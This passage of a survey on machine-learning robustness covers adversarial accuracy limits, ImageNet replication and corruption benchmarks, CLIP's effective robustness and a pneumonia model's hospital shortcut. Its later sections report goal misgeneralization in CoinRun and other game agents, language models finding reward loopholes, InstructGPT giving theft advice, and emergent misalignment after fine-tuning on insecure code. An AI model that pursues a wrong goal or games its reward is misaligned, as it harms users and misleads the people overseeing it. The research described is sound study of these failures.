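loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but E remains. E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, which scaling would not exceed. Getting close to that accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

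To find out where the last 10% comes from, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. Their average accuracy was 25 points lower on these than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have got the other 7,371 right, their average over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images *invalid* because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In some of these, the attack had produced a recognisable object from another category. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.5% and the human average to 96.5%.

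These human figures are rough, because only three researchers took part and the attack targeted the network rather than them. An attack on human vision might lower their score further. Still, the study shows that a change within the 8/255 limit is not always "imperceptible" on such small photographs, and that part of the network's apparent failure comes from the test. A gap of about 17 points remains even on valid images.

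### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Bunzel compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the 98 that defend against the standard attack were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The most robust of them was 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, which scored 99.5%. About half of Bunzel's matches on design are approximate, but the exact matches alone give almost the same average. In statistics, the median also loses efficiency on clean data in exchange for protection. Researchers disagree about whether robust classifiers must lose accuracy or lose it only because of how people train them.

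*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proved that for some data, making a classifier robust unavoidably lowers its accuracy. In the paper's example, each case has a label of +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each equal to the label times a small number, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and the small number is 0.03. A single weak feature then predicts the label barely better than chance. But the average of all of them has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is centered three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and gives the right answer 99.9% of the time.

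An attacker who may change each feature by 0.06 can move the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which leaves the same classifier right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses the strong feature alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because turning +1 into −1 would take a change of 2. Tsipras and colleagues showed that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on this data has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

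Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, replied that real images are different. They measured the distance between images of different categories in several standard collections. In CIFAR-10, even the two closest images from different categories differed in at least one input by about 0.21, nearly seven times the attacker's limit of 0.031. If the categories are that far apart, a classifier can keep its answer constant around every image and still be right about all of them. Yang and colleagues therefore blamed the loss of accuracy on training methods.

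Large distances between cases in a sample are weak evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. With thousands of features, almost any two cases are far apart in at least one of them. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, two cases would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 features, while the attacker can change each feature by only 0.06. Yet the theorem rules out such a classifier for that example.

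Human vision is better evidence for Yang and colleagues' conclusion. People recognise both ordinary photographs and most attacked ones, so accuracy and robustness must be largely compatible for photographs. The invalid images limit this argument, because a classifier that kept their original labels would disagree with what people see. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training also slightly reduced a network's error on unaltered digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* cites work that found a conflict between accuracy and robustness only for attacks that produce images unlike any natural data. The loss of accuracy is well documented for current methods, but nobody has shown that it is unavoidable for photographs.

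Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for similar weak features in real images. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a random category, then relabelled it with that category. To a person, the resulting pictures looked mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still reached about 63% accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to predict the category, even though people do not notice them. This would also explain why adversarial examples work on more than one network, since networks that learn from similar data would pick up the same patterns.

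The experiment shows that such patterns exist, but not that every adversarial example depends on them. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful about ordinary images. Both kinds of adversarial example evidently occur. When the fragile patterns are useful, a network that does not use them loses some accuracy, as in Tsipras and colleagues' example, unless it learns sturdier patterns to replace them.

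### Whether pixel changes are the right threat

Critics object that few real attackers need to keep their changes small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found little connection between the standard attack and realistic security problems. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, or try different pictures until one passes. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, mentions an experiment in which researchers put small but plainly visible stickers on traffic signs, changing a few pixels by far more than 8/255. Mistakes caused by changes that nobody chose, such as fog or a new camera, may matter more to most users than any attack.

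A limit per pixel is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same but can change many pixel values by more than the limit. Some of Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images showed a different object even though they stayed within the limit. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that better measures of visual similarity were an important direction for research.

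Defenders of the test reply that small changes are the easiest case, because a classifier that fails on them will also fail against an attacker who can make those changes and others. Bartoldson and colleagues add that if sorting tiny photographs into ten categories is still too hard, there is reason to worry about larger systems. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, defend the research on different grounds. They regard adversarial examples as a tool for finding where a network's decision boundaries lie, which is useful even without an attacker.

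By the argument from the easiest case, a low score is evidence of poor security in general, but a high score doesn't show that a classifier will withstand stickers, cropping or even just larger changes of the same kind. When Mądry and colleagues tested their digit classifier with changes slightly larger than those it had trained on, its accuracy dropped sharply. *Auto-ART* describes a later benchmark, MultiRobustBench, that tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. In the worst case across these attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

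## The same classifiers on new photographs

The attacks in the last section need somebody to choose the pixel changes. Most classifiers in use face the milder problem that photographs taken later, elsewhere or with another camera differ from the ones they learned from. In 2019 four researchers at Berkeley collected new test photographs by the same method as the old ones. This should have favoured the classifiers, but every one they tried lost accuracy.

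### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

ImageNet's creators searched the photo site Flickr for pictures of each of 1,000 categories. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then picked out those that showed the category. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated both steps. They collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and showed workers grids of 48 candidates, with instructions similar to the original ones. At least ten workers judged each candidate, and the share who picked it is its *selection frequency*. The grids also included some of the original test photographs, so the researchers could measure their selection frequencies and choose new photographs with a similar distribution. They removed mislabelled photographs by hand and ended up with 10,000, ten per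 category.

They then tested published classifiers from a decade of research.

| Classifier | Old test | New test | Drop in points | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1, 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4, 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21, 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43, 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64, 64 |

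Contests on ImageNet often used a more generous score, which counts an answer as right if the correct category is among the classifier's five best guesses. On that score the best classifier of 2018 fell from 96% to 90%, which is between the scores of the 2013 and 2014 contest winners.

### Why the order hardly changed

The obvious suspicion was overfitting to the test. Researchers had reused the same test photographs for nearly ten years and kept whatever designs scored well on them. If that had inflated the scores, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, because they came out of the most rounds of selection. They lost slightly less than the old ones. In percentages, the results lie close to the line

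new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so each point gained on the old test came with 1.11 points on the new one. Chance cannot explain the drop either, since the margin of error with 10,000 photographs is about one point. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting could still have cost every classifier the same amount, which would not show in the slope.

They think it more likely that the new photographs were slightly harder. To test this, they built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates. For one they required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the average drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. For the other they took the ten most often selected photographs in each category, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old test. All three sets had correct labels. Changing how much the workers had to agree therefore moved accuracy by 14 points, about the same as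 the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks (the usual design for image classifiers) that came after AlexNet.

A simple model shows how a harder test can lower every score and leave the ranking alone. Suppose each photograph has a difficulty t and each classifier a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

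accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

A harder test has a larger μ, which lowers accuracy at every level of skill, but the more skilful classifier still scores higher. If σ stays the same, every classifier drops by the same amount on the Φ⁻¹ scale. A drop of 0.34 takes PNASNet from 82.9% to 72.9% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 43.0%, both within about a percentage point of the measured results. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and warn against taking it for the true explanation. The model assumes that the same photographs are hard for all classifiers, which is plausible for networks trained on the same million or so images but much less so for one trained on other data.

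Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to the way the Berkeley group had matched old and new photographs. With only ten or so workers per photograph, a selection frequency is a rough estimate. A photograph that six people in ten would pick may get eight votes out of ten by luck. If many of the Flickr candidates are mediocre, more of the photographs that pass will have scored too high than too low, and the new test will be harder than its measured frequencies suggest. After remeasuring the frequencies and correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop.

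This weakens the claim that classifiers fail on a faithful copy of their own test, because the new photographs differed from the originals more than they appeared to. But the classifiers were still sensitive to those differences. When Recht and colleagues tested people on the CIFAR-10 photographs, average human accuracy was not significantly lower on the new images that classifiers misclassified most often.

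### Fifteen kinds of damage

New photographs are expensive to collect and label, and nobody can say exactly how they differ from the old ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, avoided both problems by damaging the old test photographs with a program. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

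- noise, such as the grain of a picture taken in low light;
- blur, from poor focus, a moving camera or frosted glass;
- weather, which covers snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital effects, such as pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 types of corruption comes in five severities, so there are 75 damaged versions of the test. Every classifier is tested on the same damaged images, and its score is an average, whereas robust accuracy measures performance under the worst change an attacker can find. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage developers from training on the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how well a classifier handles damage that was not in its training data.

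The score for one type of corruption is the *corruption error*:

CE = (sum of the classifier's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities)

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 types, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the types that destroy the most information, such as fog, from dominating the average.

Suppose a classifier's error rates in fog are 35%, 45%, 55%, 65% and 75%, which add up to 275, and AlexNet's add up to 370. The corruption error is 275/370, or 74%, which looks like clear progress. But suppose the classifier is also wrong on 24% of undamaged photographs and AlexNet on 44%. Hendrycks and Dietterich's second score, the relative corruption error, subtracts these at each severity:

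(275 − 5 × 24) / (370 − 5 × 44) = 155/150 = 103%

The newer classifier does better in fog only because it does better everywhere, and fog reduces its accuracy slightly more than it reduces AlexNet's. The real results were similar. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, yet Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change in relative robustness between the two generations of networks.

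### Effective robustness

A comparison on new photographs also has to separate accuracy from robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one classifier that scores 80% on the old test and 75% on the new one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5. The drops alone don't show which classifier is more robust, because on Recht and colleagues' line the drop shrinks as accuracy rises, even for networks with no special protection.

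Taori and colleagues therefore judge each classifier against the line. They fit it to 78 standard ImageNet classifiers, and write β(x) for the accuracy it predicts on the new test for a classifier that scores x on the old one. *Effective robustness* is whatever lies above the prediction:

ρ = new accuracy − β(old accuracy)

CLIP, a model that OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), scored 76.2% on the old ImageNet test and 70.1% on Recht and colleagues' new one, known as ImageNetV2. The line predicts

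1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4

so CLIP's effective robustness is 70.1 − 64.4 = 5.7 points. (Taori and colleagues fit their line on a scale that stretches accuracies near 0% and 100%, so their own method could give a slightly different figure.) An ordinary classifier with CLIP's old score would have lost nearly 12 points, and CLIP lost 6.

A training method can raise ρ while making a classifier worse, if it lowers accuracy on both tests but lowers it less on the new one. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in new-test accuracy that the method brings to an otherwise identical classifier. One of their tests used short video clips and scored each classifier on its worst frame in each clip. Networks trained against adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but their relative robustness was −8.5. They were more accurate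 than their low accuracy on the original test would predict, but less accurate than ordinary networks.

### Gains that did not carry over

By 2020 researchers had many methods for making classifiers more robust to blur, noise and pixel attacks. Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers, 86 of which used such a method, and found that the gains mostly did not extend to unaltered photographs. The correlation between effective robustness to artificial corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24. For pixel attacks it was −0.05. Recht and colleagues had found the same on CIFAR-10, where a network adversarially trained with Mądry and colleagues' method fell almost exactly on the line with all the others.

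Performance on some single corruptions, such as brightness and blur, predicted performance on new photographs better than the average over all corruptions did. But networks trained on brightness changes or blur gained no substantial effective robustness on new photographs, so the correlation does not give developers a way to improve it.

There were exceptions on ImageNet-R, a natural test made up of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of the usual objects. A network trained on heavily altered images had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on it, and one adversarially trained network reached 22.7 and also gained accuracy. The benefit of training on artificially altered images evidently depends on the kind of natural change in the test.

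On ImageNetV2, the classifiers furthest above the line had much more training data, and even they gained little. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories was 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above it. Another, trained on 300 million images, was 0.23 points below. When Taori and colleagues cut the ordinary training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size, the networks became less accurate but stayed on the line. The number of images alone therefore seems to matter less than where they come from.

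### Learning from pictures with captions

CLIP was trained to match about 400 million images from the internet with the text that accompanied them. To use it as a classifier, a user lists the category names, and CLIP picks the one that best matches the photograph. This is called *zero-shot* classification because CLIP has not trained on any of ImageNet's labelled examples for the task. Across seven natural shifts, the zero-shot models closed up to 75% of the gap in accuracy between ImageNet and the shifted photographs, far more than any earlier method.

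The researchers then fitted a simple classifier on top of CLIP, using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on the old test rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had previously taken the field about three years. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose to 75.9%, but the line predicts 74.6% at the new ImageNet accuracy, so effective robustness fell from 5.7 points to 1.3. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and by 2.8 on a collection of sketches, and the average over the seven shifts fell slightly.

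CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in both its training data and its use of language, but its robustness comes mainly from the data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) separated the two effects by training CLIP-style models on ImageNet pictures with captions. Their accuracies fell on roughly the same line as those of ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise found that zero-shot models were robust when trained on any of several large web collections, but not when trained on captioned ImageNet pictures.

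That also limits how far CLIP's robustness extends. Its training collection contained almost nothing resembling the standard set of handwritten digits, and CLIP identified only 88% of those digits correctly, fewer than a simple statistical model working directly on the pixels. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's advantage over standard models mostly did not carry over from natural shifts to artificial ones, just as robustness to artificial changes had not carried over to natural ones.

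### Tests that no longer surprise

Web-scale training has also made the older benchmarks harder to interpret. Blur and JPEG artefacts are common online, so a good score on ImageNet-C may now show only that a model saw similar damage in training. *LAION-C* (2025) instead uses six distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on the web, and compares the models with people tested in a vision laboratory. The distortions were hard for many current models, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers, so human performance is no longer the obvious standard for robustness on this kind of test.

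Models that answer questions about images can face more kinds of shift. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that models with strong scores on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, charts or screenshots, and that benchmarks rarely vary the wording of the question systematically. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tested whether a model that does well on one shifted test also does well on another. After removing the part of each score that ordinary test performance predicts, much as Taori and colleagues do, it found no general pattern. Results on the same two tests could agree for one model and conflict for another, so a good result on one shift is weak evidence of a good result on another.

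Much of the testing software has also gone without recent updates. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, found 28 such tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. In January 2026, only five had received changes to their main code in the previous 180 days.

### A pneumonia model at another hospital

In medicine, the new photographs may come from another hospital. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They scored each network by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above one without, so guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from both institutions scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals.

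About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A rule that used only the source of an X-ray, and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every other, would have scored 0.861 on the combined data. The researchers found that a network could identify the source of an X-ray almost perfectly. Identifying the source raised the score on the combined data but didn't help distinguish one Indiana patient from another.

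In real use, a system can also fail by rejecting a photograph without grading it, and an accuracy score computed on the accepted photographs does not count these failures. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied clinics in Thailand where nurses used a Google system to screen photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%) as not good enough to grade, partly because of poor lighting.

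### Whether this is just generalization

If better classifiers also do better on new photographs, "robustness" may just be another name for generalization. That appears to follow from a theorem in *Robustness and Generalization*, where Xu and Mannor (2010) proved that a learning algorithm generalizes if and only if it is "weakly robust".

In their definition, an algorithm generalizes if, as the number n of training examples grows, its expected loss on a new example ends up no higher than its average loss on the training examples. It is *weakly robust* if, for each n, there is a collection Dₙ of possible test sets of n examples with two properties:

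1. The probability that a fresh test set belongs to Dₙ approaches 1 as n grows.
2. In the limit, even the worst test set in Dₙ gives an average loss no higher than the training loss.

For one half of the proof, suppose, for example, that no single loss exceeds 1, a fresh test set falls outside Dₙ with probability 0.01, and the worst set inside Dₙ has a loss 0.02 above the training loss. The expected loss is then at most 0.01 × 1 + 0.02 = 0.03 above the training loss, and both terms shrink to zero as n grows. For the other half, suppose that no such collections exist. Then there are arbitrarily large n at which a fresh test set has some fixed chance of a loss that exceeds the training loss by some fixed amount. The average loss on a large test set is close to the expected loss, so the expected loss must also exceed the training loss, and the algorithm does not generalize.

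The second property is weaker than a worst-case guarantee because Dₙ may leave out any test set that is sufficiently improbable. "Fresh" means drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A set of Indiana X-rays would be a very improbable draw from the other two institutions, so an algorithm could fail on all such sets and still be weakly robust. The theorem therefore equates generalization with robustness to random variation between samples from one distribution, and does not cover a change of source. Xu and Mannor leave mismatched training and test data to future research, but they conjecture that a similar guarantee would hold with an extra term that depends on how far apart the two distributions are.

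This fits Freiesleben and Grote's argument that robustness is a separate concept, for which generalization is necessary but not sufficient. They also distinguish robustness from extrapolation, in which the inputs may be unfamiliar but the relation between input and answer stays the same. That relation can also change. In 2020 a dry cough and a lost sense of smell were clear signs of COVID-19, but by the end of 2022 the virus had mutated and these symptoms were less common. A model could have generalized perfectly to new patients in 2020 and still have failed two years later. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, also hold that generalization is not enough, but they build on Freiesleben and Grote's definition, so they add little independent support.

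The best evidence against measuring robustness separately is that, among standard ImageNet classifiers, accuracy on the old test predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. A developer choosing between two of them therefore learns little from a separate robustness score. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* objects that current evaluations view robustness "through the lens of standard generalization" by relying on measures such as accuracy. Effective robustness only partly answers this objection. It subtracts the accuracy predicted from the old test, but that prediction depends on the classifiers used to fit the trend line, and CLIP would score low against a line fitted to similar zero-shot models.

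Even so, a model can become more accurate on new data from its training source without becoming more accurate on data from other sources. Fitting CLIP to ImageNet's training images made it much better on new data from ImageNet's source and slightly worse on average elsewhere. The pneumonia network generalized well to new patients at the institutions it had learned from, partly by using a shortcut that could not work in Indiana.

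## A game-playing agent that kept its skill and lost its aim

A classifier makes more mistakes on unfamiliar photographs, and these lower its accuracy score. A system that acts can also fail by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers demonstrated this in 2021 with a simple video game. In altered levels, their *agent*, a program that chooses actions, still avoided lava and monsters but ran past the coin, which had been its only source of reward in training.

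### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game, CoinRun, to test how well agents play levels they have not trained on. The character starts at the far left of each level, and the only reward is for reaching a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle in between ends the level.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, then tested it on levels where the coin lay at a random, reachable spot. The agent generally ignored the coin, sometimes running into it by accident but often missing it and carrying on to the end of the level. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the modifier was the coin's position, and the agent was robust on one target, getting through the level, but not on another, collecting the coin.

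Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* on 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that always moved right, jumping or ducking at random, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding obstacles. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. It missed the coin in about 41% of levels, but some of those misses may be deaths on the way, so it may have run past the coin in fewer levels than that.

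Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Doing this in 2% of levels cut the number of times the agent ran past the coin by roughly two-thirds, and larger shares cut it further. The agents also died or got stuck more often, perhaps because reaching a coin in an awkward place is harder than running right.

A few moved coins can make such a difference because the ordinary levels contain no information about which aim is correct. Let R be the true reward, 1 for getting the coin, and let R′ be a substitute, 1 for reaching the right-hand end. Armstrong and colleagues, following the original team, define the failure by two conditions:

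in training: the agent's behaviour ≈ the best behaviour for R′ ≈ the best behaviour for R

in testing: the agent's behaviour ≈ the best behaviour for R′, which differs from the best for R

If the coin is always at the end, R and R′ are equal on every level, so training cannot favour one over the other. If the coin is halfway along on a high platform, an agent that runs underneath it earns 1 under R′ but 0 under R, so training begins to favour agents that go to the coin.

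The substitute does not have to match the true reward perfectly. In another of Koch and colleagues' games, the agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened with one. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

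### Capability and objective robustness

The vocabulary for this failure came from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposed measuring robustness along two axes, roughly capabilities and alignment, because a system can lose either one in new conditions. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) supplied definitions based on the agent's *behavioral objective*, which is what it appears to be optimizing.

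- An agent has *capability robustness* if it performs well on its behavioral objective even outside the training conditions.
- It has *objective robustness* if perfect pursuit of its behavioral objective would still be acceptable by the standard of the objective it was trained on.

Koch and colleagues first called what happened in CoinRun an "objective robustness failure". When they published a revised version in 2022, they renamed it *goal misgeneralization*. The two properties can combine in four ways:

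| | The aim carries over | The aim does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| **The skill carries over** | The agent gets the coin wherever it lies | The agent clears the obstacles and runs past the coin |
| **The skill does not carry over** | The agent heads for the coin but dies or gets stuck | The agent heads elsewhere and dies or gets stuck |

The cells in the lower row are hard to tell apart in practice. The slides for Langosco, Koch and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* illustrate a loss of skill by changing the contrast of the picture the agent receives. If the agent then flounders, its path gives little evidence of where it would otherwise have gone. A reviewer who commented on Hubinger's post doubted that there is a clear divide and expected performance simply to improve with more data and larger models.

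In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) sharpen the distinction by requiring that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They test this by asking whether a little further training would bring out the ability. Without this requirement, an agent that cannot reach a coin on a high platform might count as having the wrong aim.

### How skill can add to the harm

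Koch and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can cause only accidents, whereas a competent one with the wrong objective can steer towards arbitrarily bad outcomes, and becomes more dangerous as its skill improves. This understates accidents a little, since their own example is a self-driving car that fails to brake. In CoinRun, the agent with the wrong aim only misses a coin.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that scored worse when it skilfully pursued the wrong aim than when it failed to navigate. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, earning points for each correct visit and losing points for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order often led the way, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent still followed, steering competently around obstacles as its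 score became increasingly negative. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which hurt its score much less.

Mikulik suggests that for some systems we might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective, which runs against the usual assumption that more robustness is better. The 2022 paper *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that methods which usually improve generalization may be ineffective or harmful when the goal is wrong. For instance, more practice on ordinary CoinRun levels would make the agent better at running right.

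Testing only the agent's skill does not reveal the problem, because the agent would often survive to the end of a level wherever the coin was. Counting the coins it collects on new levels of the ordinary kind would not reveal it either, because the coin is always at the end of those too. The tester has to move the coin away from the wall, and so has to suspect beforehand that the agent may have confused the two.

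### Whether the agent failed

The agent's training levels were equally consistent with "get the coin" and "run to the end", and only the researchers knew which one they meant. One could therefore object that the agent did nothing wrong, and that "failure" is a label observers apply afterwards. Koch and colleagues concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin, but reply that this ambiguity is what makes the problem difficult.

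Another of their experiments strengthens the objection. They trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. Nobody had decided which object was right, so this was a mistake only if the agent was supposed to collect gems. The choice can also depend on chance. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization* describes more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of this maze. Changing only the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training, could change which object an agent preferred.

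The objection shows that the agent is not to blame, but for an engineer deciding whether to use it, the right aim is the one its user wants, either coins or a fast run to the wall. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) makes a related point using the philosopher Saul Kripke's question of what makes one rule the correct continuation of a finite set of examples. Kripke's answer was a community's continuing practice of correction. But a benchmark is "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases", so it cannot be used to correct a model on a case that nobody included.

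An agent can learn the wrong aim even when its training rewards are enough to identify the right one. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, agents earned points for apples and lost points when monsters caught them. Shields protected against monsters but earned nothing. Agents trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. The rewards they had received were enough to show that shields had no value of their own. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

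A deeper version of the objection concerns the word "goal". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Koch and colleagues need only a weaker notion, in which an agent has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict what it does. But even in this sense, their CoinRun agent as a whole had no single wrong aim. It had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases, past the spot the critic rated highest. "Run right" therefore describes the actor, while "reach the wall" describes the critic.

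### Settling the aim earlier

Developers would rather find such ambiguities before deployment. Armstrong and colleagues' method, ACE, compared the training levels with unlabelled pictures from 50 test levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, which falls short of the "solving" in the paper's title.

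*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) has an opponent choose the training levels, somewhat as Huber's opponent chose the bad data. The opponent looks for levels with high *regret*, the gap between the reward the agent earned and the most it could have earned. If the agent runs past a reachable coin, it earns 0 out of a possible 1, which makes the opponent more likely to select that level. An opponent that only minimised the agent's reward could choose levels where no agent can earn much, which would teach the agent nothing about the aim. Using regret still works only if the available levels include some where the two aims conflict.

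### Robustness in AI safety agendas

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published by Amodei, Olah and colleagues in 2016, listed robustness to distributional shift as one of five research problems and listed flawed rewards separately. It gave the example of a cleaning robot whose office habits are dangerous on a factory floor. Shah and colleagues follow this division and place goal misgeneralization under distributional shift, because the CoinRun reward was correct and the agent began to fail when conditions changed. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes the contrasting case, in which language models found loopholes in the reward itself. Those models score well on the reward while doing something unwanted, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly.

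*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), made robustness and alignment two of its four headings. Its robustness problems were mainly extreme events and deliberate attacks. The CoinRun failure fits awkwardly into this scheme because an ordinary change of conditions caused it and the result was an agent with the wrong aim. Renaming "objective robustness" moved the failure further from the engineers' vocabulary, but Hubinger defines a robust agent as one that performs well on its training objective in new conditions, which still requires both skill and aim to carry over.

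### Evidence from language models

Games like CoinRun make it easy to see which goal an agent has, partly because their designers arranged the levels to reveal it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) objects that some demonstrations rely on crude differences between training and testing, and that nobody can yet prove which goal a system learned. It adds that developers are unlikely to deploy a system whose badly wrong goal comes with a loss of skill.

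Language model failures are harder to classify. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early assistant that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store despite training meant to make it harmless. The model may have learned the wrong aim, or its raters may have rewarded such advice because they were told to put helpfulness first during training. According to *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a companion post, the classification depends on how the raters would have reacted to a polite refusal, which is difficult to establish afterwards.

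Jan Betley and colleagues found a broader effect, reported in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). They fine-tuned language models to behave badly on one narrow task, writing insecure code, and the models also behaved badly on unrelated tasks, for example by giving malicious advice. Researchers were surprised by how far the effect spread, and they call it emergent misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups it with goal misgeneralization. The two are only partly alike, because in emergent misalignment the training examples were themselves bad.

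*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) asks how much of a model's error comes from consistent pursuit of the wrong thing. It uses the standard decomposition

error = bias² + variance

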